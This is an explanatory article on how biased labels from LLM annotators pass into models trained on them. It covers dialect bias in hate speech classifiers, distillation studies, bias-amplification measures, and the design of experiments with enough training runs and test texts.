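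The people who label the sample should not see the LLM's answers. In an experiment with 350 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that those who saw an LLM's suggestions strongly tended to adopt them. If the people labelling the sample do the same, their labels will match the LLM's too often, and the correction will be too small.

The correction also applies only to the texts the researcher sampled from. A firm that corrects its figures for last year's applications can't assume that the LLM will make the same errors on this year's.

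Finally, this method corrects totals and averages but not individual labels. If a recruiter checks one application in ten and accepts someone whom the LLM rejected, that person's corrected value is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, where 1 means accepted and 0 means rejected. This makes sense as part of a sum, where the 10 counts that person and nine similar applicants whom nobody checked. Those nine are still labelled "unsuitable", and a model trained on the dataset would learn from those labels.

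### Which groups should people label most?

A simple random sample usually contains few members of a small group, which makes the corrected gap imprecise. In the hiring example, 100 checks would cover about 80 younger applicants and 20 older ones, and the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 9 points. Checking 50 from each group would reduce this to about 6 points, as much as doubling the size of the simple random sample would. The formula allows different sampling rates because $\pi_i$ can differ between groups. Each correction would count 16 times for a younger applicant and 4 times for an older one.

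Mehrotra and colleagues developed a method that automatically decides how many human ratings to collect from each group. The groups are made up of annotators, not the people described in the texts, and the method estimates each group's average rating of offensiveness or politeness. The researchers first collect some human ratings at random and train a small model to predict the LLM's error from an annotator's age, gender, race and education. They then collect more ratings from the groups with the largest predicted errors, weight the results to allow for the unequal sampling, and update the predictions after each batch.

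The test used GPT-5.2 with 200 human ratings per task. For people aged 50 and over, the table shows how many ratings each method collected and how far its estimate was from the group's true average.

| Task | Ratings, random sampling | Ratings, targeted sampling | Error, random sampling | Error, targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Politeness | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 |

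Both methods were far better on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, which was off by at least 24 points for this age group. Most of that improvement came from using human ratings at all, and targeting added little. Targeting also raised the offensiveness error for people aged 18 to 34 from 2.4 to 7.3 points, and the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0.

The targeting method also collected fewer ratings from Black annotators than random sampling did (6.8 on average instead of 9.0), even though other studies found that LLM labels match Black annotators' views of offensiveness less closely than White annotators'. A researcher who needs a reliable estimate for a particular group should therefore set a minimum number of human labels for that group in advance.

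## Do models trained on LLM labels inherit the bias or increase it?

The most direct evidence on what models learn from biased LLM labels comes from hate speech detection. Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3 flagged tweets in African American Vernacular English more often than tweets in Standard American English. This result shows a gap between dialects, but it doesn't show that training widened the gap. In principle, training can widen a gap in the labels, copy it or remove it.

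### Hate speech classifiers trained on GPT-4 and Llama-3 labels

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets. They trained classifiers on the LLM labels for each dataset, then ran the classifiers on tweets in AAVE (which they call African-American English) and in Standard American English. The classifiers put AAVE tweets into categories such as "hate", "offensive", "abuse" and "racism" more often than Standard American English tweets. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless AAVE tweets (a higher false positive rate).

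The false positives are stronger evidence than the overall share of tweets flagged, because even a perfect classifier would flag more of the AAVE tweets if they contained more abuse. The false positive rate is calculated only from tweets labelled non-abusive in the reference data, so a difference in the amount of abuse can't explain a gap in that rate. But the rate depends on who supplied the reference labels, because annotators who don't know the dialect may mistake a friendly insult for abuse, as the classifier does.

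One remedy is to use reference labels from people who speak the dialect. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in AAVE labelled all the tweets with many AAVE features. Judged against those labels, GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger in AAVE more than twice as often as in General American English. SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, had a false positive rate of 60% on AAVE, compared with 25% on General American English. The study covers anger rather than hate speech and involved no training on LLM labels, but it shows that speakers of the dialect would call many of these detections mistakes.

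Okpala and Cheng also tried dialect priming, which means mentioning the dialect in the prompt. Human annotators are less likely to call a tweet offensive once they know it is in AAVE, but priming led the LLMs to put even more AAVE tweets in the harmful categories. This is surprising because Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more favourable towards Black people when a text stated race openly. Naming a dialect may affect models differently from stating a race, or it may add a second cue to the one already in the grammar.

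### Classifiers trained on human labels have the gap too

A dialect gap in a trained model doesn't prove that the LLM annotator caused it. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) examined classifiers trained on five datasets that predate LLM annotation. In almost every case, the classifiers flagged tweets in language typical of Black Americans more often than tweets in language typical of White Americans.

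In *AAEBERT* (2022), Okpala, Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with BERT, a small language model, on eight human-labelled datasets. They used 999 tweets from each group. A statistical model had sorted the tweets by how closely their language matched that of mostly Black or mostly White neighbourhoods, so the groups reflect dialect and location rather than the writers' own account of their race. The table shows the average probability that BERT gave to the main harmful label in each dataset.

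| Dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 35.7% | 13.9% | 21.8 points |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 20.9% | 6.5% | 14.4 |
| OffensEval | Offensive | 34.6% | 20.4% | 14.2 |
| Founta | Abuse | 25.7% | 12.5% | 13.2 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 11.1% | 1.6% | 9.5 |
| HatEval | Hate | 14.7% | 8.9% | 5.8 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 9.3% | 6.8% | 2.5 |
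| AbusEval | Explicit abuse | 7.4% | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The gap is in the same direction in all eight datasets, but the largest is twelve times the smallest. A comparison of LLM labels with human labels therefore has to use the same dataset for both.

Vocabulary explains part of the gap. According to the 2019 study, many AAVE tweets contain words that are slurs when other people use them, and the classifiers associated those words with hate and offence. Among tweets containing one such word, a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves, the classifier labelled the White-aligned tweets as hate speech substantially more often.

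A trained model can acquire a bias even from perfect labels. If a dataset's builders find tweets by searching for slurs, most of the AAVE in it may come from abusive tweets. The dialect then predicts abuse within the dataset, and a classifier that learns this will flag harmless AAVE elsewhere. The base model is another possible source of bias, since it learned from other text before it was trained on the labels, and replacing the annotator would fix neither problem.

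Researchers can isolate the annotator's contribution by training the same base model on the same tweets twice, once with human labels and once with LLM labels. Any consistent difference in the dialect gap must then come from the labels. Okpala (2024) set up this comparison for GPT-4 in a doctoral dissertation, *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms*. The later paper's main finding is that models trained on LLM labels have a dialect gap, but this does not show whether human labels would have produced a smaller one.

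### Is it inheritance, amplification or only a gap?

The headline finding shows only that a gap exists. To work out how much of it is inherited and how much is amplification, researchers also need the LLM annotator's labels and reference labels for the tweets on which they test the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags AAVE tweets 14 points more often than other tweets, and the gap in the reference labels is 4 points. If GPT-4's labels for those tweets also have a 14-point gap, the classifier inherited 10 points of bias and added none. If GPT-4's gap is 9 points, the classifier inherited 5 points and added 5. The classifier behaves identically in both cases, but a better annotator would remove all 10 points of bias in the first case and only 5 in the second.

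Inheritance is still the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Törnberg's audit found that LLM annotators rate AAVE messages as angrier and usually more toxic than standard versions with the same content. Dialect features recur throughout a text and across thousands of texts, so a small model has many chances to learn the error.

### How a trained model can exceed its labels

Suppose an LLM annotator labels 55% of one group and 45% of another "suitable", and nothing in the applications except group membership helps to predict the label. A well-trained model learns these two probabilities exactly. If it must then choose a single label for each person, it matches the LLM's labels most often by always choosing the more likely one. It therefore labels everyone in the first group "suitable" and nobody in the second, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

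This model matches the LLM's labels 55% of the time. A model that drew labels at random in the right proportions would keep the gap at 10 points, but it would match them only

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$$

of the time. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will therefore pick the one with the larger gap. The probabilities themselves are accurate, and their averages still differ by only 10 points. All of the amplification happens when the model turns a probability into a category.

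Real applications contain other information, which limits the effect. Suppose 80 of every 100 applications in each group are clear-cut, half of them suitable and half not. The other 20 are borderline, and the LLM accepts 15 of them in the first group but only 5 in the second, so the totals are again 55 and 45. A model that can recognise the clear cases will label them correctly, but it will accept all 20 borderline applications in the first group and none in the second. The totals become 60 and 40, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20, whereas the gap would not grow if there were no borderline cases.

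Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the positive label for text $x$, and let $t$ be the cut-off above which the text gets that label. The gap in average probabilities and the gap in hard labels between groups A and B are

$$E[p(x) \mid A] - E[p(x) \mid B] \qquad \Pr(p(x) > t \mid A) - \Pr(p(x) > t \mid B)$$

These two numbers can be far apart, and the second can also be the smaller one. Suppose an LLM annotator labels 30% of AAVE tweets and 10% of standard English tweets as hateful, and dialect is the only clue available to the trained model. The model then predicts a probability of 0.3 for every AAVE tweet and 0.1 for every standard one. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it flags nothing and the gap disappears. If a moderation team lowers the cut-off to 0.2 to catch more hate speech, the same model flags every AAVE tweet and no standard ones. So a team that checks for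 bias at one cut-off can't rely on the result at another.

Okpala and colleagues reported average probabilities for BERT, so the 21.8-point gap for the Davidson dataset could correspond to a larger or smaller gap in the share of tweets that a platform would remove.

Whether a gap has grown can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Okpala and colleagues retrained BERT with a method that discourages the model from relying on dialect. On HatEval, the ratio between the two groups' average probabilities fell from 1.65 to 1.44, but both averages rose and the difference between them grew from 5.8 to 8.6 percentage points.

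### How training can shrink a gap

A trained model can also be fairer than its labels, because learning from many examples averages out random errors. In the invented hiring dataset, the LLM annotator rejected 30 of the 100 suitable older applicants but only 16 of the 400 suitable younger ones. Suppose its errors are random within each age group and the applications clearly show who is suitable. The trained model will then give suitable applicants a probability of acceptance of 0.70 if they are older and 0.96 if they are younger. For unsuitable applicants, the probabilities will be 0.02 for older ones and 0.06 for younger ones.

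Both 0.70 and 0.96 are above 0.5, so every suitable applicant gets the right hard label and the 15-point gap disappears. But the older applicants still have lower probabilities, which matter if the firm uses the scores differently.

| How the firm uses the scores | Under 50 | 50 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "suitable" | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| Accept everyone above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
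| Shortlist the 400 highest scores | 50% | 0% | 50 |

With a shortlist of 400, the suitable younger applicants fill every place. A firm that tested the model's hard labels but ranked people by its scores would have missed the bias, which is hidden only in the hard labels.

If the LLM's errors instead followed a pattern, such as one involving outdated job titles, the gap could also remain in the trained model's hard labels.

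Bias that depends on names may be harder for a small model to learn than bias that depends on dialect. Suppose an LLM annotator accepts people with Black names 3 percentage points less often, and 20,000 applications contain 5,000 different first names. Each name appears about four times, so the acceptance rate for a single name has a standard error of around 25 points, much larger than the penalty. But many base models have already learned which names people use in similar contexts. If the model treats 2,000 applications with Black names as one group, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and the model can learn the penalty. Whether it does will depend on the base model and the data.

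### An experiment on reliability

Random errors don't always average out in practice. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on four datasets, using either the original labels or labels from two small versions of the LLM Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 7 billion parameters). They trained each model five times and measured its accuracy and how many texts got the same prediction in every run. They didn't compare social groups, so the results concern reliability, not social bias.

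| Dataset | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 3B labels | Accuracy, 7B labels | Same prediction in all runs, original labels | Same prediction in all runs, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Products | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 88.5% | 77.5% |

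LLM labels were almost as good as the original labels for film reviews, where the task is simply to tell praise from criticism. They were much worse for manifestos. For toxic tweets, the classifier trained on the larger LLM's labels was less accurate than the one trained on the smaller LLM's. Both LLMs are small by current standards, so a leading LLM would probably do better.

When a classifier was trained on the 7B labels for manifestos, fewer than a third of the texts got the same prediction in all five runs. If a classifier is that unstable, its gap between groups may also change from run to run, so a larger gap than the one in the labels could be due to chance in a single run rather than amplification.

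Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the LLM and RoBERTa did worst on "minority classes" (labels that few texts have, not minority groups of people). On toxic tweets, accuracy fell by about 7 points with the 7B labels, but the F1 score, which here gives each category equal weight, fell from 75.2 to 56.5. Lu and Smith warn that such errors can amplify existing biases. This could happen if one group's texts often belong in a rare category, but they didn't test it.

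They also tried replacing some of the 7B labels with the original ones. Replacing the labels the LLM was least certain about did little to improve accuracy, and slightly lowered it on toxic tweets. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples worked better, and raised accuracy on manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%. Neither method would catch biased labels that the LLM assigns confidently and consistently.

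### What distillation studies add

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. Researchers have compared the biases of students and teachers more thoroughly than those of LLM annotators and the models trained on their labels. The two settings aren't exactly alike, because a student often gets the teacher's probabilities together with correct labels, while a model trained on an LLM annotator's labels may get only hard labels.

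A student model can pick up behaviour from its teacher that its training examples never show directly. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher to recognise objects whatever their colouring. The teacher gave the same answer for an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a small model trained without the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two, although it never saw a recoloured image during training. When the teacher had not been trained to ignore colour, the student's score was considerably lower.

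Ojha and colleagues add that an otherwise fair student can inherit biases from an unfair teacher in the same way. So a trained model might learn how an LLM annotator reacts to a name or pronoun even if the dataset contains no paired texts. But the colour experiment used image models, and the student picked up less of the teacher's behaviour when the two had very different designs.

Some student models rely on misleading cues more than the teacher models they learn from. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. It measured how much worse each model did on examples where the shortcut fails than on ordinary ones. Very small students generally had larger gaps than their teachers, and a better teacher didn't always help. For the smallest students, replacing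 a medium-sized teacher with a larger one raised the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points under standard training.

Some of the increase is less alarming than it sounds, because students did about as well on difficult examples as similar models trained without a teacher. The gap grew because they did better on ordinary examples. An identity cue can act as a shortcut, but most of these tests involved shortcuts in general, not social groups.

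Other students turned out fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared demographic groups in datasets that included CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and HateXplain, a collection of hate speech. Students trained with a teacher were fairer than those trained without one, and some were fairer than the teacher. The result depended on the temperature $T$, a setting that controls how confident the teacher's probabilities look to the student:

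$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for category $i$. With two categories, a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$ becomes about 0.69 at $T = 5$ and 0.52 at $T = 40$. Higher temperatures made students fairer, but the improvement did not hold at the extreme values of 20, 30 and 40, possibly because the probabilities are then so close to equal that they carry little information.

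Hard labels correspond to a temperature close to zero, where the most likely category gets a probability of 1. High temperatures produced the fairest students, so the same improvement in fairness may not occur when a firm trains a model on an LLM's hard labels. Soft labels might restore some of it, though Mohammadshahi and Ioannou didn't test LLM annotators.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary with difficult examples, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou compared how often demographic groups got the positive label and how often the models made mistakes about them. Together, the results show that student models do not consistently increase or reduce their teachers' bias.

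Close agreement with the teacher also doesn't show whether a student has inherited its bias or increased it. In one of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's tests on ImageNet, a large image dataset, learning from a teacher raised a student's overall accuracy only from 68.6% to 69.9%, but its relative accuracy changed significantly for 190 of the 1,000 object categories. Chance alone would produce about 50 such changes at the 5% threshold they used. Wang (2026) argues more generally in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student can keep its teacher's main score while its behaviour towards subgroups changes.

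For example, the recruitment model matched its LLM annotator 88.6% of the time. At that rate, the two would differ on about 114 of 1,000 applicants. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were older and all 114 differences were in that group, the model would differ from the LLM on more than half of the older applicants.

Recent work on language models finds similar hidden changes in other behaviour. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) didn't measure social bias, but they warn that student models can become less truthful, or worse at moral judgements, while their ordinary performance holds up.

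### Gender, age and filters for training data

None of these experiments trained a model on LLM labels and then compared its results for men and women, or for older and younger people. The closest evidence on gender is a 2022 study by Stoychev and Gunes, cited by Mohammadshahi and Ioannou. It found that compressing models that recognise facial expressions can amplify their gender biases. This evidence is indirect, because compression can mean shrinking an existing model rather than training a new one on its labels.

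We can't generalise from the dialect results to gender, because LLM annotators consistently rate AAVE lower on many questions, but whether they rate women or men lower depends on the occupation. A model trained on these labels could learn to penalise women in some jobs and men in others if it uses the job title. If it can't distinguish the jobs, the two penalties would largely cancel out.

Age bias may be easier to learn than name bias, since most résumés contain dates. If 20,000 applications are spread evenly over 40 graduation years, the training data contains 500 examples of each year, enough for a model to learn a penalty of 5 or 10 points. The model could also detect smaller effects by combining neighbouring years. Experiments would have to show whether models actually learn these penalties.

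The same issue arises on a much larger scale with the small models that select educational web text for training LLMs, such as the one behind LLM-jp-4. As with a shortlist, a cut-off can turn a slight difference in ratings into a large difference in which documents remain, and the next LLM learns from those documents. We can't infer from hate speech classifiers whether educational filters do this to AAVE texts. It would be worth testing, because the LLMs in Törnberg's audit were far less likely to call the writers of AAVE texts educated.

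## How can you test whether a trained model amplifies bias?

To test for amplification, researchers subtract the group gap in the LLM annotator's labels from the trained model's gap on the same texts. But a difference of a few points can also come from a small test set or one unlucky training run. To find out what widened the gap, researchers also have to train the same base model on several sets of labels.

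### Splitting the final gap in two

Let $T$, $L$ and $R$ be the group gaps in the trained model's labels, the LLM annotator's labels and the reference labels. Then

$$T - R = \underbrace{(L - R)}_{\text{inherited bias}} + \underbrace{(T - L)}_{\text{amplification}}$$

The table applies this to an invented hiring example with equal numbers of men and women.

| Source of the labels | Men "suitable" | Women "suitable" | Group gap |
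|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| LLM annotator | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Trained model | 45% | 37% | 8 |

Of the final 8 points, 4 came from the LLM's labels and the model added the other 4. To remove the model's 4 points, a developer would have to look at the base model, the training and the cut-off.

Either part can be negative. Suppose the recruiters who supplied the reference labels had found 44% of men and 36% of women suitable, an 8-point gap. The LLM would then have understated the gap by half, and the trained model's 4 points of amplification would have brought it back to 8. $T - L$ shows whether training widened the gap, but researchers need the reference labels to judge whether that made the result worse.

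All three gaps must be measured on the same texts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined an image generator that seemed to exaggerate the gender bias in its training data. When the prompts matched the training captions word for word, average amplification fell to 0.68%. The same mistake in hiring would be comparing the LLM's gap on applications for nursing jobs with the trained model's gap on applications for engineering jobs.

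The test texts should also be new to the model. A model that has memorised its training texts will repeat the LLM's labels for them, so $T - L$ will be zero no matter how it treats new applicants. The LLM annotator therefore has to label the test texts as well, with the same prompt.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, used this subtraction to study automatic marking of school science answers. They compared pupils still learning English with other pupils, using labels from human markers. BERT models trained on about 1,400 answers per question widened the gap in top marks by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the five questions, adding between 3% and 9% to the gap already in the human marks. The study involved no LLM annotator, but it is good evidence that text classifiers can amplify a gap, at least when trained on few examples.

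Wang and colleagues also split amplification by type of error. For groups A and B,

$$T - L = (FP_A - FP_B) + (FN_B - FN_A)$$

$FP$ is the share of the whole group that the model moves from the negative label to the positive one, and $FN$ is the share it moves the other way. In the hiring example, the model might accept some men whom the LLM rejected, equal to 5% of all men, and reject others whom the LLM accepted, equal to 2%. Men's acceptance rate would then rise by 3 points. For women, the figures might be 3% and 4%, so their rate would fall by 1 point. The sum is (5 − 3) + (4 − 2) = 4, with 2 points from the extra acceptances of men and 2 from the extra rejections of women.

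### Published measures of amplification

Much of the research on measuring amplification used images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that identify an activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. They gave each activity $o$ and gender $g$ a bias score,

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c$ counts the images with that activity and gender. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions, so the bias grew by 17 points. To summarise a dataset, the researchers averaged this growth over all activities:

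$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|}\left(\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right)$$

Here $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde{b}$ is the score in the predictions, $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ is the number of genders. The condition under the sum limits it to the gender with more than half the images. The average was 5.0 points for activities, and 3.6 points for objects in COCO, another image dataset.

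This measure is easy to apply because it doesn't require correct labels for the new images, as long as they resemble the training images. But it uses each group's share of the people with a label, while the group gap uses how often each group gets the label. In the hiring example, men are 52.5% of the people the LLM labels suitable and 54.9% of those the trained model labels suitable, so the measure gives 2.4 points, although the group gap grew by 4.

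The measure can miss amplification entirely when there are more than two groups. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to age bands. Suppose the labels accept 40 of 50 younger applicants, 20 of 30 middle-aged ones and 10 of 50 older ones. The trained model accepts the same 40 younger applicants, all 30 middle-aged ones and nobody older. The measure counts only groups that make up more than a third of the people accepted in the labels, which here means only the younger group. That group's share is 40 out of 70 in both the labels and the model's decisions, so the measured amplification is zero.

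Groups of unequal size cause another error. COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, even though images of women are more likely than images of men to contain an oven. The measure therefore associates ovens with men. When a model linked ovens more strongly with women, the measure showed a 10-point reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky also separated two directions of influence. The share of men among people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Yet the model had found slightly too few keyboards in images of men. Its real fault was guessing "man" too often when it saw a keyboard. A model that screens applications normally doesn't predict gender, so only the influence of the group on the label matters. Their measure for that direction, in simplified notation, is

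$$\frac{1}{|G||O|}\sum_{g,o} s_{go}\left[\Pr(\hat{o} \mid g) - \Pr(o \mid g)\right]$$

where $o$ is a label in the data and $\hat{o}$ is the same label in the model's predictions. The sign $s_{go}$ is +1 if the group gets the label more often than average in the data and −1 otherwise. In the hiring example, men rise by 3 points with a positive sign and women fall by 1 point with a negative sign, so the average is 2. With two groups and one label, the result is half of $T - L$ whenever the labels favour the first group.

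The measure fails when the LLM's labels show no gap between groups. If the LLM accepted 40% of both men and women, and the trained model accepted 44% of men and 36% of women, $T - L$ would be 8 points. But the measure would be zero, because neither group would be above average in the LLM's labels. Both signs would therefore be negative, and the rise for men would cancel the fall for women.

Models can amplify bias even when their training data look balanced. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained a second model to guess a person's gender from an image's labels, and another to guess it from the first model's outputs. Their measure is

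$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the success rate using the outputs of a model with accuracy $a$. For $\lambda_D(a)$, the researchers randomly changed correct labels until they were no more accurate than the model. In a version of COCO where men and women appeared equally often with every object, the success rates were 63.2% and 52.9%. The difference of about 10 points was as large as in the unbalanced data.

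The suggested explanation is that a dataset can be balanced for its labels but not for everything else in the images. If children appear more often with women and also in cooking scenes, a model may use children as a sign of cooking. But the guesses based on the model's output used its raw scores, while the guesses they were compared with used plain categories. Raw scores contain more information, which may account for part of the 10 points.

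Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, kept the idea of guessing but made it directional. They measure how well a person's group predicts the label, once for the data ($\Psi^D$) and once for the model ($\Psi^M$), and calculate

$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

This works on balanced data, and it treats a small bias as more serious if the data had almost none to begin with. Tokas and colleagues point out that it is a poor fit for hiring. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, both groups have a 25% chance, but DPA counts the data as biased because the four possible combinations of gender and outcome aren't equally common. In the example with 8 points, the best guess for both men and women is "unsuitable", since most people in both groups get that label. If researchers measure prediction by accuracy, knowing the gender doesn't help, so DPA can't detect that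 the gap has doubled.

For two groups and one label, the difference $T - L$ is easier to interpret than any of these measures. When a model assigns several labels, researchers should report the result for each one, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

### Training the same model on four sets of labels

Even an accurate value of $T - L$ doesn't show whether the LLM annotator caused the problem. The following experiment combines designs from several studies and is not itself a published protocol. Researchers label one collection of texts in four ways, train the same base model on each version, and compare the four models on the same test set. The gaps in the table are invented.

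| Training labels | Trained model's group gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 2 points |
| Human labels with random errors, at the LLM's error rate | 1 |
| LLM labels made with identity cues removed | 5 |
| LLM labels | 8 |

Switching from human to LLM labels raises the gap by 6 points. The other two models help to explain the increase:

$$8 - 2 = \underbrace{(1 - 2)}_{\text{random errors}} + \underbrace{(5 - 1)}_{\text{other patterns in the LLM's labels}} + \underbrace{(8 - 5)}_{\text{identity cues}}$$

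The model trained on human labels is the baseline. The reference gap is zero, so this model's 2-point gap must come from its training labels, the base model or the way it learned. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can treat male and female versions of an application differently even if its training labels are unbiased. Without this baseline, researchers would blame the LLM for all 8 points.

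The random errors show how much of the change comes from less accurate labels, regardless of whom the errors affect. They should occur at the same rates as the LLM's errors, for both suitable and unsuitable people. In the invented dataset from the start, where the LLM disadvantaged older applicants, it rejected 46 of 500 suitable people and accepted 26 of 500 unsuitable ones. The researchers would therefore change 9.2% of the recruiters' "suitable" labels and 5.2% of their "unsuitable" labels, chosen without regard to age. On average, 48% of each age group would then count as suitable. Both sets of labels would be 92.8% accurate, but only the LLM's would have an age gap, of 15 points.

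If the model trained on LLM labels has a larger gap than the one trained on random errors, the pattern of the errors caused the difference. Such patterns can have a large effect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. On several datasets, the models found fewer of that group's positive cases, while their results for the other group stayed stable. Changing the labels did considerably more harm than removing the group's examples from the training data.

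You can measure the effect of identity cues by having the LLM label a copy of each text without names, pronouns or dates that reveal age. The model still trains on the original text, so that only the labels change. In the table, hiding the cues from the LLM lowers the gap from 8 to 5 points. The 4-point difference between this model and the one trained on random errors comes from other patterns, such as a penalty for career breaks.

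Hiding a graduation year can make the LLM less accurate, so the researchers have to check its new error rate and, if necessary, make a second set of random errors to match. This comparison is also hard to do for dialect, because rewriting AAVE in standard English changes nearly every sentence and may alter the meaning.

The four models need comparable cut-offs too. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the COCO predictions from 2017 and found that the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, although men appeared in 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off so that the shares matched, the measured amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' correction method reduced it only to 2.1. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing each cut-off on separate texts so that all four models accept the same overall share of people. They should then repeat the comparison at the cut-off the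 firm will actually use.

### Paired texts for the trained model

A paired-text test can show whether training strengthened the reaction to a particular cue. Researchers run pairs of texts that differ only in that cue through both the LLM annotator and the trained model. If replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers the LLM's acceptance rate by 1 percentage point and the model's by 3, the name affects the model more than the LLM. If the model accepts men's and women's texts at very different rates but changing the name makes no difference, it must be relying on other features of the text.

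A small effect doesn't prove that the model learned little bias, though. Suppose each training label is a correct value plus a bias $B$ that depends on the applicant's gender. The model sees the text $x$ and has to infer the gender, so let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the applicant is a man. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, the paired-text gap is then

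$$\text{gap}_{\text{biased labels}} = \text{gap}_{\text{correct labels}} + \left(E[B \mid \text{man}] - E[B \mid \text{woman}]\right)\times E\left[\pi(x_m) - \pi(x_f)\right]$$

where $x_m$ and $x_f$ are the male and female versions. If the labels favour men by 4 points and a new name raises $\pi$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the biased labels add only 1.2 points to the paired-text gap. If the researchers also change the pronouns, the clubs and the name of a women's college, and $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95, they add 3.6 points. It is therefore worth testing one version with a single cue changed and another with all the cues changed.

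You can estimate the gap for correct labels by giving the same pairs to the model trained on human labels, provided those labels are unbiased.

### How many training runs?

Two training runs on the same labels can produce different gaps, because training starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order. Wang and Russakovsky found that these random choices had little effect on accuracy but often a large effect on fairness. Even with five runs for each of three kinds of image model, they couldn't tell which kind amplified gender bias most. But 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed reported results without error bars.

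The usual error bars for one training run understate the uncertainty, because they only account for the choice of test examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech model six times, changing only the random starting point (the seed). Results for Black speakers, whom the models served worst, varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as a single run's confidence interval suggested.

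A single run could also have missed the amplification that Wang and colleagues measured for English learners. On one question, the amplification averaged 0.97 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.81. If the results follow a bell curve, about one run in nine would show no amplification or a reduction.

To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two sets of training labels with 80% probability, researchers need roughly

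$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for each set, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap between runs. With $\sigma$ at 1 point and a difference of 2 points, the formula gives four runs, and the usual correction for small samples raises this to about six. With $\sigma$ at 3 points, they need about 36.

Models trained on LLM labels may need more training runs if their gaps between groups vary as much as their accuracy. For toxic tweets, Lu and Smith found that the standard deviation of accuracy across five runs was 0.2 points with the original labels and 5.3 points with labels from a 7-billion-parameter LLM. A standard t-test would be unsuitable when the spread differs this much between two sets of runs, because it assumes equal spread. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used Welch's t-test, which drops that assumption, to compare five student models trained with a teacher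 model and five trained without one.

Researchers also have to test the version of the model that the firm will deploy. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification can vary greatly during training, so a result from an early version may not apply to the final one.

### How many test texts?

More training runs don't make up for a small test set, because every run uses the same texts. For a gap between two groups in one set of labels, the number of people needed in each group is

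$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that get the label. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the requirement of 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. With rates of 41% and 39%, the answer is about 9,400 people per group.

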